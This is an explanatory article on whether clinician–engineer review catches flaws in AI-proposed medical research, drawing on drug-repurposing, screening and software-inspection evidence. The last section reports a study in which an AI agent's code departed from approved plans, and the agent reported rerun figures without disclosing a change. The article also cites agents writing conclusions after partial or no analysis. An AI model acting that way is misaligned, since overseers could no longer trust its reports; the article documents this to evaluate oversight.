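# Clinician–engineer review of AI-proposed medical research: what it adds and where it falls short

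## What AI systems propose in medicine and who checks it

In clinician–engineer review, a clinician and an engineer work together to check a medical research proposal from an AI system before anyone uses laboratory time or recruits patients to pursue it. The proposal may be a hypothesis, a study plan or a design for a diagnostic model. The clinician judges it by what is known about the disease, the treatment and its harms. The engineer, who builds or analyses data, code and models, judges whether the technical work behind it is sound. Each revises their view in response to the other's.

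The case for such a check starts with AI systems proposing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. The developers of Robin, an AI system for drug discovery, estimate that it cuts the mental work in one round of discovery from about 900 human hours to less than two, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug candidates* (2026). *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate answer immediately and at almost no cost. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it settles only part of the question. Use of the software also extends beyond a few AI companies. Technology Networks reports that more than 10,000 laboratories already use a prototype of Biomni, a biomedical research agent.

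### One proposal, from idea to patient

In 2025 an AI system proposed ripasudil, an eye medicine approved in Japan for glaucoma, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration. The disease is a leading cause of irreversible sight loss in rich countries and has few treatments. Testing an existing medicine against a disease it isn't approved for is called drug repurposing. It suits AI systems because the medicine already has a safety record and because the relevant biology is often published years before anyone connects it to the new disease.

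Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues describe in *Robin* (2025) how the AI system of that name produced the proposal. They built it at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, from several agents. (A language model is an AI system trained on text that writes and reasons in words; an agent is a language model that also uses tools and acts in steps.) Given the name of the disease, Robin drew on 151 papers to list ten mechanisms that might drive it, and a language model ranked them. The top-ranked mechanism was a failure of waste disposal in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. This layer normally engulfs the debris that the light-sensing cells shed, but does so poorly in patients. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers and produced a ranked list of 30 drug candidates that might restore the process.

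Human review began here, when the team went through the ranking and took five candidates from the top into the laboratory. This is the earliest and cheapest point for a review to stop a candidate, since nobody has yet ordered a drug or grown a cell.

In its study plan, Robin proposed feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, which are close to what the cells encounter in the eye. The researchers instead used beads that light up once swallowed, because beads were available. At this stage too, a reviewer could reasonably have asked whether a cell that swallows more beads also clears more debris.

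In the experiments, one of the first five candidates, a laboratory compound called Y-27632, raised the cells' uptake. In a second round of ten more drugs, ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme, raised it more. Robin's data-analysis agent found a 7.5-fold increase over control cells with ripasudil, while a human analyst working from the same data found 1.75-fold. The human also removed background signal, but the preprint describes that background as minimal, so this step does not obviously explain a fourfold gap. The version that *Nature* published in May 2026 gives 1.89-fold, according to Clinical Laboratory International. All three figures show an increase, but someone rerunning the analysis would have questioned the size of the effect.

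All of these experiments were done on cells in dishes. Ghareeb's 2026 note on *Robin* mentions further validation in cells taken more directly from human tissue, but a proposal must normally still pass through animal studies, a trial protocol, an ethics committee and a regulator before it reaches a patient, and it can be stopped at any of these stages. Well before then, a clinician would ask whether ripasudil can reach the back of the eye, where macular degeneration occurs, because doctors use the drug for conditions at the front. The review *Fibrotic Remodeling in Retinal Vascular Diseases*, which discusses ripasudil for a different retinal problem, notes that it remains difficult to get such small-molecule drugs to the back of the eye in effective and lasting amounts. Retina Today's *Dry AMD Pipeline 2026* (2026), a chart of the treatments in development, does not list ripasudil. Robin's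 makers told The Scientist, for *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that the drug needs further validation before anyone can call it a viable treatment.

Reviewers could therefore have stopped ripasudil when the team chose its candidates, when it settled the study plan, when it read the data, or when someone first considered giving the drug to patients. Stopping a proposal early saves the most money and effort, but reviewers then have the least evidence to go on. If they reject a sound proposal (a false rejection), they may never find out, because nobody runs the experiment that would have shown them wrong.

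### What the systems hand over

The people who judged ripasudil received it as an entry in a ranked list, with a written report supporting it. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system with similar output, in which a set of agents generate hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in pairs and rewrite the winners to produce a research proposal for a scientist to read. One agent acts as a "virtual peer reviewer". The system's best-known use is drug repurposing. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026) reports that Google's researchers used it to look for approved drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and that some of its suggestions went on to laboratory tests. Google's team has also used it to look for treatment targets, which are molecules in the body that a drug might act on, in liver fibrosis. A target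 is further from use in patients than a repurposed drug, since a safe compound that acts on it may not exist yet.

A researcher gives OpenScientist a question and, optionally, a dataset. Over ten rounds by default, the system writes and runs analysis code, searches the medical literature and updates its findings. For one of the tasks in *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) gave it the records of 325 people and a grant application, and asked it to work out which blood marker best predicts the protein deposits of Alzheimer's disease on a brain scan. The proposal here is a finding with tables and graphs, so it looks more finished than a hypothesis, but the choices that could invalidate it are in the code.

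The Medical AI Scientist, described in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), designs diagnostic models. Its tasks included grading diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, from photographs of the eye. It produces a model design, the code to train the model and a draft paper, and software supplies both the medical and the engineering considerations.

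These differences affect what a reviewer has to check. A drug hypothesis is a paragraph or two that a reviewer can test mostly against what they already know, while a trained model comes with code that someone has to read. Wu and colleagues concede that their system's designs can become too intricate to implement faithfully, in which case the code may simplify parts of the design without flagging the change. A reviewer who read only the draft paper would then be approving a method that nobody had run.

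### Four ways a proposal can be bad

When reviewers assess a proposal, the hardest fault to establish is often that it is false, and four other faults are easier to look for.

- *Clinically irrelevant*: the idea is true or workable, but of no use for any decision about patients. If no tolerable dose of ripasudil can reach the back of the eye, its effect on cells in a dish is a fact of this kind.
- *Unsafe*: the idea would expose study participants or later patients to harm out of proportion to the likely benefit. Robin also suggested an experimental compound, KL001, that no human has ever taken, and a plan to move it straight from the dish into patients' eyes would be unsafe. (Nobody has made such a plan.)
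- *Already tested*: somebody has done the work, and the proposal presents it as new. Y-27632 comes close, since earlier studies had shown that it restores the engulfing of debris in these same retinal cells.
- *Technically unsound*: the data, code or model cannot support the conclusion. In early runs OpenScientist read blank cells in a spreadsheet as zeros, so people who had never had a brain scan counted as people whose scan was clear.

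The third of these faults is not always clear-cut. Ghareeb and colleagues reasonably took the earlier work on Y-27632 as confirmation that Robin's reasoning was sound, and a compound with a known effect can be a useful benchmark in an experiment. The fault is testing such a compound in the belief that the result is uncertain. This differs from being unoriginal, since an obvious idea that nobody has tried may still be worth trying. In a commentary on Robin and Co-Scientist, summarised by Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine points out that the confirmed hypotheses from both systems largely recombine facts already in the literature. When people on Twitter called ripasudil obvious in retrospect, one of Robin's developers took it as good news, because it meant they believed it.

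Technical unsoundness is the fault that someone reading only the summary is most likely to miss. In the OpenScientist case, the code ran without error messages and the output looked normal. Roberts and colleagues found the error because they ran the same study ten times and audited the results. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI research agents, reports a cruder fault. A manual reading of the agents' answers showed that some had written down a conclusion after doing only part of the analysis, or none of it.

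### Three arrangements under one name

In most laboratories, the person who asks an AI system for a proposal also checks it. Daniel Raftery, who directs a metabolomics centre at the University of Washington, told AAMC's *Medical school lab scientists get a new partner* that the ideas he gets from AI are sometimes wrong and sometimes contain the start of an idea he had missed. He has to work out which are which. In its terms for Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind similarly says that the tool does not replace scientific or clinical expertise and that users are responsible for the decisions they make with it.

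Anything more formal than this tends to go by names like "expert review" or "co-reasoning", and those names cover arrangements with little in common.

A human pair is a clinician and an engineer who review a proposal together. Their review is co-reasoning because each can influence the other's thinking. For example, the clinician's doubt about a dose can change what the engineer looks for in the data. Averaging two separate scores is not co-reasoning, even if one comes from a clinician and the other from an engineer.

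A panel drawn from one profession may be larger and more careful than a clinician–engineer pair but still have only one kind of training. The ten people who rated the Medical AI Scientist's draft papers are an example. Wu and colleagues chose them for having more than five years of first-author publications in AI for healthcare. In one caption, they call the raters "medical experts" and specify that they were PhDs or postdocs. Those are research credentials, which do not establish that any of the raters treated patients.

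A simulated pair is software that supplies both the clinical and the engineering view, with no person in either role. Wu and colleagues introduced the phrase "clinician–engineer co-reasoning" for a simulated pair of this kind, a step in the Medical AI Scientist in which language models repeatedly revise an idea using medical evidence and technical methods. Without further argument, evidence that this step improves ideas does not show that review by a human clinician and engineer would do so, or vice versa.

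*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a paper from the same month, also uses the term "co-reasoning", but for a physician working out a patient's diagnosis with an AI system. The reasoning is shared between one person and one program, and it concerns a patient rather than a research proposal.

### How researchers measure whether review works

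Studies of all these arrangements lean on a few technical terms.

Rater agreement is how closely independent reviewers' scores of the same item match. Researchers usually give it as a coefficient that corrects for luck:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. Ghareeb and colleagues showed experts the same pairs of drug hypotheses more than once, and the experts picked the same winner 61% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so by this formula the coefficient is only about 0.22. This measures the experts' agreement with themselves, which is normally higher than agreement between different experts.

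Blinded raters do not know who or what produced the item they are rating. For *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), fifteen blinded experts scored manuscripts from four AI systems. Wu and colleagues also removed the fonts and page layouts from papers by human authors, so that a conference's house style would not reveal their origin. This kind of blinding cannot hide writing style, so an experienced rater may still guess the source.

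A model judge is a language model that scores the output of another AI system. It is inexpensive and consistent, but it can make the same mistake every time. The judge that ranked Robin's drug candidates repeated its own choice 88% of the time, or about 0.76 after the same correction. On average, about seven of its top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. But Robin's developers had used experts' choices to write the judge's instructions, so some of that match may come from the instructions.

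An ablation is a test in which researchers remove one part of a system and see what changes. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports one. In its system, one agent talks to patients by video while a second plans the clinical reasoning, and the evaluation included a version without the planner. Researchers could test what a simulated pair contributes in the same way, by switching off only the co-reasoning step in the Medical AI Scientist and having blinded raters compare the resulting ideas with those from the full system. Comparing the full system with a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 cannot show this, because the two also differ in their literature search and in the other stages an idea passes through.

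## Why two kinds of expert might catch more than one

A clinician and an engineer know different things, so together they should stop more bad proposals than either would alone. This argument depends on five premises, any of which could be false.

1. The flaws in AI proposals fall into different fields, some clinical and some technical. If nearly all of them were clinical, a second clinician would be more use than an engineer. The premise also fails if most bad proposals are bad because the biology turns out differently from what anyone could have predicted, since no reviewer can catch that at a desk.
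2. Each expert sees the flaws in their own field. This is false if the expert is in a hurry, or works from a summary in which the flaw doesn't show. An engineer who read OpenScientist's report and skipped its code would have had no reason to suspect that blank cells had become zeros.
3. Each expert says what they see. A clinician may keep quiet on the assumption that the engineer has already checked, or may object in terms the engineer can't use. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes the translation of clinical requirements into technical specifications as slow and heavy on communication, partly because many experienced clinicians don't know what AI models can and cannot do.
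4. Discussion reveals flaws that neither would find alone. Suppose a clinician knows that the sickest patients struggle to lie still in a scanner, and an engineer knows that the training data leave out blurred scans. Only when they talk does it emerge that the model has hardly seen the patients it is for. The premise is false if such flaws are rare, or if the two mostly tell each other what both already know.
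5. Somebody acts on the verdict. Review achieves nothing if it comes after the money is spent, or if the team is free to ignore it. Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, looked at 24 studies that designed a new AI tool for clinicians. In 19 of them the designers consulted clinicians mainly at the later stages, when an objection to the basic idea is expensive to accept.

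If discussion revealed nothing, two separate reviews could still be worth having. The other four premises are needed even for that.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 100 proposals, of which 60 are sound, 20 have a clinical flaw, 10 have a technical flaw, and 10 have a flaw visible only to someone with both clinical and technical knowledge. Each expert catches 80% of the flaws in their own field, 10% of those in the other's field, and none that require both kinds of knowledge. Each also wrongly rejects 10% of the sound proposals. Either expert can veto a proposal, and their errors on any given proposal are independent.

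With no review, 40% of the proposals that go forward are flawed. A clinician working alone lets through 4 of the clinical flaws, 9 of the technical ones and all 10 of the combined ones. That leaves 23 flawed proposals and 54 sound ones, so about 30% of what goes forward is still flawed.

If an engineer also reviews the proposals separately, a clinical flaw gets through only when both experts miss it, which happens in 20 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 3.6 proposals. For technical flaws, the number is 10 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8. All 10 proposals with combined flaws still pass, for a total of 15.4 flawed proposals. Both reviewers pass 60 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 48.6 of the sound proposals, so the flawed share of those that pass is 15.4 ÷ 64, or about 24%. If the experts then discuss the proposals and catch half of the combined flaws, the share falls to 10.4 ÷ 59, or about 18%.

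| Arrangement | Flawed proposals passed | Sound proposals passed | Flawed share of what passes | Sound proposals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 60 | 40% | 0 |
| Clinician alone | 23 | 54 | 30% | 6 |
| Two clinicians, separately | 18.9 | 48.6 | 28% | 11.4 |
| Clinician and engineer, separately | 15.4 | 48.6 | 24% | 11.4 |
| Clinician and engineer, with discussion | 10.4 | 48.6 | 18% | 11.4 |

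Any second reader will catch something, so the row for two clinicians is a useful comparison. Adding a second clinician here lowers the flawed share from 30% to 28%, while adding an engineer instead lowers it to 24%. Most of the benefit of separate review therefore comes from having a second reviewer from a different field.

The assumption that experts catch 80% of the flaws in their own field is optimistic. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which a journal planted nine major errors in each of three trial reports and invited 607 of its reviewers to take part. On average, they found 2.6. If each expert in the example caught only 30% of the flaws in their own field, the flawed share would be about 38% after the clinician's review alone and about 37% after adding the engineer's separate review. That is a small improvement for the loss of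 another five sound proposals. Pairing experts from different fields does little unless each is good at finding flaws.

### When both experts miss the same things

The mathematics of this problem comes from software engineering. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, gave every possible fault a difficulty for each checking method, defined as the chance that the method misses it. A method's overall miss rate is its average difficulty across faults. For two methods A and B applied separately:

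chance that both miss a fault = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is positive when the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. If B is the same kind of check as A, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Repeating one kind of check therefore never catches more faults than multiplying the miss rates would predict, and it catches fewer whenever some faults are harder than others. Two different kinds of check can catch more than predicted, because their covariance can be negative.

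In the invented example, the clinician misses 57.5% of the 40 flawed proposals and the engineer misses 75%. If their misses were independent, about 17 proposals would get past both. Only 15.4 do, because the engineer is better at catching the flaws that the clinician tends to miss. The difference would be larger without the combined flaws, which neither reviewer can catch.

A small change to the example removes most of the gain. Suppose that both experts rely on the AI system's write-up, and that half of the clinical flaws and half of the technical flaws concern details that the write-up leaves out. Neither expert can see those 15 flaws. With the clinician alone, the flawed share is about 37%. Adding the engineer lowers it only to 36%, and the engineer still rejects as many sound proposals as before. Giving the engineer the code and the clinician the underlying studies would help more than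 adding a third reviewer who read the same write-up.

Breast screening data show how much a second reader of the same kind adds. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 mammograms at two Dutch screening units. A single radiologist caught 63.9% of the cancers, and two caught 68.8%, counting a cancer as caught if either flagged it. Two equally skilled radiologists whose misses were unrelated would have caught 87%. Some of the shortfall may have arisen because second readers could see the first reader's opinion, although they tried not to look before deciding. But much of it probably arose because radiologists with the same training tend to miss the same faint tumours.

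Duijm and colleagues also calculated that replacing the second radiologist with two radiographers, the staff who take the images, would have raised the catch rate to 75.2%. This is encouraging for mixed teams, but it compares three readers with two. The three would also have sent more women for further tests (1.96% against 1.39%), and a group that flags more images will find more cancers whatever its training.

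### Separate review and joint review

Journals have tested what an expert from another field adds when the reviewers don't discuss the paper. In a randomised trial at the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*) sent every manuscript to two clinical reviewers and some to a statistician as well. Among the 115 papers they analysed, the statistician's review raised quality by an extra 5.5 points on a scale from 36 to 180, from an average starting score of 84.5. Quantitative methods, clarity of reporting and study design improved most. Suggesting a reporting checklist to the clinical reviewers had no clear effect, so a checklist may be a poor substitute for an expert from a second field.

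Papers without a statistician in the trial didn't get a third clinical reviewer instead, so the design can't separate the effect of another reader from the effect of another field. The largest improvements were in quantitative methods, which suggests that the field mattered, since an extra clinician would be unlikely to help most there. However, 13 of the 39 statistical reviewers held medical degrees, so the two fields weren't fully separate. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools this trial with one other and finds an average gain of 0.58 standard deviations, but the same team ran both trials at the same journal.

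The closest long-running practice for judging what discussion adds is software inspection, in which reviewers read a document or a piece of code separately and then meet. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues compare two AT&T studies in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. In one, covering 20 design inspections, only about 5% of the faults first came up at the meeting. In the other, covering more than 100 code inspections, the figure was 33%, with a range of 0% to 80%. They could not find a simple explanation for the difference. In the field notes, which covered 40% of the code inspections, only 30% of the faults found at meetings followed a visible discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the rest just because they were looking at the code a second time.

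Meetings can also lose faults that reviewers found on their own. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* reports on 31 teams that inspected a requirements document. Members first listed defects individually, then met to agree on a team list. On average, the meetings dropped more real defects than they added. Teams that put more effort into the meeting gained more from it.

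These inspectors mostly shared one kind of training. A clinician and an engineer have more to tell each other, which is a reason to expect more from their discussion, though the later experiments on group discussion test this more directly. The inspection results favour having each expert write down their objections before the meeting and requiring a reason for deleting any of them. The pair then keeps what separate review would have found and adds anything that comes out of the discussion.

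### The cost of false rejection

In the invented example, the joint veto rejects about 11 of the 60 sound proposals, compared with 6 for the clinician alone. Rejecting a proposal only when both experts object would reduce that loss, but it would also let through many flawed proposals. Exactly one expert objects to 33 of the 100 proposals, and 22 of those 33 are flawed. Ignoring these objections would leave 39% of the accepted proposals flawed, almost the same as with no review. When two people are chosen because they know different things, a correct objection will usually come from only one of them.

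Screening programmes that let either reader recall a woman face a similar trade-off. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 mammograms for which the second radiologist did not know the first one's opinion. The second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, or about 6.5 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. A screening programme can accept these false alarms because further tests show that the woman is well, but a rejected proposal usually gets no further check.

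Discussion can recover some of these losses. In the Dutch data from Duijm and colleagues, having the two radiologists discuss their split decisions, instead of recalling every woman either had flagged, avoided 25 referrals and missed one cancer. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) describes two years of such meetings at one British unit. Of 815 women with split readings, 312 were recalled, and 40 of those had cancer. In the invented example, if discussion saved half of the sound proposals the experts disagreed on, the pair would lose about 6, no more than the clinician alone. But this assumes that no one is ever persuaded to drop a correct objection, and the software meetings suggest that this would sometimes happen.

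The harm from rejecting a sound proposal depends on how many proposals the laboratory can test. If it has room for only 20 of the 100 and picks at random from those that pass, it will test 12 sound proposals with no review, 14 after the clinician's review, 15 after two separate reviews and 16 or 17 after a joint one. Rejecting some sound proposals does no harm here, because more sound proposals pass than the laboratory can test. An AI system that produces ideas faster than people can test them creates this situation. However, the calculation treats all sound proposals as equally valuable. If reviewers are quicker to reject unfamiliar ideas, they may lose the few that would have mattered most.

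When the laboratory could test every proposal that passes, whether to add the engineer as a separate reviewer depends on the stakes of each test. Adding the engineer stops 7.6 more flawed proposals but loses 5.4 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if pursuing a flawed proposal does at least 0.7 times as much harm as pursuing a sound one does good. A week of work on cells in a dish probably falls below that threshold, and a trial that exposes patients to a useless drug is well above it. It therefore makes sense to use the veto much more readily before a trial than before a small experiment.

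### Where the pairing comes from

Clinicians and engineers worked in mixed teams long before AI systems proposed research. Stanford University's Biodesign programme, which trains inventors of medical devices, has put engineers and physicians together since 2001. *Outcomes from a Postgraduate Biomedical Technology Innovation Training Program* (Brinton, Kurihara and colleagues, 2013) describes teams of four and an experimental format that paired one engineer with one clinical fellow. The teams watched hospital work for two months and listed at least 200 unmet needs. They discarded most of the list and could start inventing only after four or five months. Mentors asked each team to look for the most important risk that it could check most cheaply, and celebrated when a team gave up an idea as a result.

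That is similar to early review of AI proposals, and the programme's reported results include 26 companies and more than 150,000 patients treated. But Brinton and colleagues had no comparison group of teams from a single field. About half of their clinicians also had formal engineering training, so some of the benefit may have come from people who could do both jobs. The teams also found it hard to speak freely. Conflict typically arose while they were narrowing their list of needs, and a psychologist met with them about every other week.

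Regulators later adopted the general idea. The first of the ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), from the US FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA, calls for multidisciplinary expertise throughout a product's life. IMDRF, the international forum of device regulators, kept this principle in its own *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) is more specific and calls for expertise in both the AI technology and the context of its use. None of these principles requires the experts to meet or gives either of them a veto.

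Wu and colleagues write that their simulated pair follows a process that parallels how people form medical hypotheses, but they cite no study of clinicians and engineers doing so.

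## Past errors that a clinician or an engineer could have caught

Several well-documented errors in medical AI offer a rough test of the premises behind pairing clinicians with engineers, because it is possible to trace which fact revealed each flaw, who knew it and when. The best-known come from a pneumonia model of the 1990s, a wave of COVID-19 imaging models and an algorithm for allocating extra care. People, not AI systems, proposed and built all of these, but AI systems that design medical models work from the same kinds of hospital data and can make the same errors. A 2026 study adds errors made by an AI agent that wrote its own plans and code.

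### Flaws that took both kinds of knowledge

In the mid-1990s a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The network was a strong candidate for the project's planned clinical trial, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

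A less accurate program, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question such a rule. The modellers took it to the doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia but decided that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to send patients with asthma home would have taken away the treatment that made them low-risk.

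The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk, but nobody could read the network to check. The team knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they abandoned it because they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person can find the coefficient for asthma and change it.

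They were right to worry. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of readable model to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern reappeared, along with two similar ones that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, and the likely explanation is again earlier and more aggressive care. The doctors of the 1990s could probably have explained these two patterns as well, but nobody asked them to because the rule-writing program hadn't produced either one.

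Checking the model's accuracy would not have exposed any of this, since the patterns were true of the data. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths could use the asthma pattern as it stands. The pattern becomes dangerous only when hospitals use the model to decide who gets a bed. Someone can see that danger only if they know what the model learned, what it is for and how hospitals treat people with asthma.

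A similar flaw did reach patients, in an algorithm that US health systems used to select people for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores and the data behind them for 49,618 patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

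The health system was using predicted cost as a stand-in for illness. At the score above which patients entered the programme automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, because health systems spent about $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in illness would raise the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

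Both of the facts needed to spot this error were already known. Developers across the industry knew that such tools predicted cost, and the Society of Actuaries had scored the ten most widely used ones on how well they did so. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients for the same level of need. A practising clinician might well not know this, because it comes from research on health systems, so it also matters which clinician does the review. The team that finally connected the two facts included people from hospital medicine and a business school. Their remedy was to change what the algorithm predicts. A version trained on chronic illness put nearly twice as many Black patients in the highest-risk group as one trained on cost (26.7% against 14.1%). HealthExec reports that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

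A clinician who knows about a shortcut of this kind can warn of it before anyone builds the model. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* tests this with pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so a model can score well on X-rays by recognising drains in patients already diagnosed. In the public dataset used, about 60% of the training images with a pneumothorax appeared to show a drain, compared with 10% of the others. A clinician warned about this in the request, and a coding agent, taking the engineer's place, adjusted the training. Patients with drains accounted for 60% of the false alarms from an unadjusted model and 31% of those from the adjusted one. The paper cautions that the experiment does not establish that the agent could find a shortcut nobody had told it about.

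### Flaws that one expert could have caught

Early in the pandemic, researchers hurried to build models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis* reports on a systematic review that found 2,212 studies and examined 62 closely. None of the 62 models was of potential clinical use.

Sixteen of the 62 papers took comparison images from a collection of pneumonia X-rays, often without mentioning that every patient in it was between one and five years old. Children are far less likely than adults to get COVID-19, so a model could score well just by telling children from adults. A radiologist alone would probably have recognised small children's chests from a handful of the images, and an engineer alone could have read the ages in the collection's description. The reviewers pointed out the flaw only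 after the papers were public, and some of the papers they examined had already passed peer review.

Other errors in these papers were technical. People had merged public image collections and republished them under new names, so developers sometimes tested a model on images it had trained on. One group reported an independent test on a dataset that contained both of the group's training collections. An engineer could have found this overlap by tracing the files, but medical knowledge would not have revealed it. The pneumonia data from the 1990s had a milder technical problem, which anyone who plotted the heart rates would have noticed. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered all normal values as zero.

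Some of the hazards the reviewers describe take both clinical and engineering knowledge to recognize. Staff usually take a chest X-ray from behind, but they take it from the front when a patient is too ill to move. A model may therefore learn to treat the angle as a sign of severe disease. Hospital staff know why the angle varies, and an engineer knows that a model will use any difference it can find.

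The review team's ten members worked in five pairs, four of which combined someone with a clinical background and someone without one. The team recommended that journals also use reviewers from both fields. This is a useful precedent, although the members of each pair judged papers independently before settling their disagreements, and the review did not compare mixed pairs with single-field ones. Of the 320 papers that remained after full-text screening for relevance, 258 failed a quality check, mostly because they documented too little of their method. In the larger group of rejected papers, the most common omission was how the researchers had chosen their final model. Any pair of reviewers would face the same limit, because they can ask for such details but cannot find a flaw in a step that nobody has described.

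### Good plans and faulty code

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues (a different team from the makers of the Medical AI Scientist) tested an agent on data for which they already had a published analysis. The data covered 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London with injections for "wet" macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the retina. The original study measured how long eyes took to reach good vision, how long they kept it and how long they took to decline to poor vision.

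The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three modes: a chatbot, a coding tool and a more independent assistant that could choose its own methods. The researchers ran each of three tasks three times in each mode, for 27 runs in total. In nine runs, the agent saw only the data and had to pose two research questions. In another nine, it received the aims of the original study, wrote an analysis plan and carried it out. In the remaining nine, it carried out a plan that the researchers had written from the original paper.

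The 18 questions were reasonable. Two graders with experience of eye research gave them an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. A third of the questions were about the effect of completing the initial course of injections. The more original ones, such as those about ethnic differences in outcomes, tended to score low on feasibility because the dataset lacked the necessary variables. A clinician who read only the questions might have approved them for their importance and left an engineer to discover that the data couldn't answer them.

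The agent chose suitable statistical methods in all nine of its analysis plans, but its code often departed from them. The two plans that the researchers rated highest led to the worst results. One called for eyesight to be analyzed as a continuous measure, in steps of five letters on an eye chart. The agent's script instead sorted eyesight into categories and crashed, and the agent then reported figures from a corrected rerun without disclosing the change. The other plan explicitly excluded the number of injections from the main formula, but the code included it. This lowered the estimated effect of starting eyesight on reaching good vision from a hazard ratio of 1.434 to 1.329. (A hazard ratio of 1.434 means that eyes reach good vision at a 43% higher rate for every five extra letters they could read at the start.) The least specific plan produced one of the most accurate analyses. Nine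 plans are too few to establish that plan quality and code quality are unrelated, but they do show that approving a plan is not enough to ensure that the analysis is correct.

Giving the agent a plan written by the researchers fixed one problem but left another. In seven of the nine runs with its own plan, the agent had analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 for the first outcome. It had used "less than" where the reference analysis used "less than or equal to", which dropped the eyes exactly on the boundary. With the researchers' plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number. But all eight included the number of injections in the formula, even though the plan excluded it and explained why. The hazard ratio was 12% to 15% too low in four of these runs and almost exactly right in the other four, so comparing the results with the published value would have revealed the mistake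 only half the time.

The most misleading run divided the patients' follow-up time into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of accuracy similar to AUC, from 0.749 to 0.867, so the error looked like an improvement. The run also showed that eyes with better sight at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. In its write-up, the agent called this paradoxical and confidently explained it. A clinician would probably have objected to that passage, and an engineer would then have had to search the code for the cause.

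Running the agent again was a poor safeguard because all six chatbot and coding-tool runs that started from the study's aims made the same boundary error. Comparing them would have suggested that 5,794 was correct. Repetition had exposed OpenScientist's blank-cell error because its runs disagreed. The Moorfields case is closer to the pattern that Littlewood and colleagues describe, in which a repeated check keeps missing the same faults. The agent could even have produced the right number from memory, since the model recalled the published figure of 5,978 when asked about the original study in a separate session without the data.

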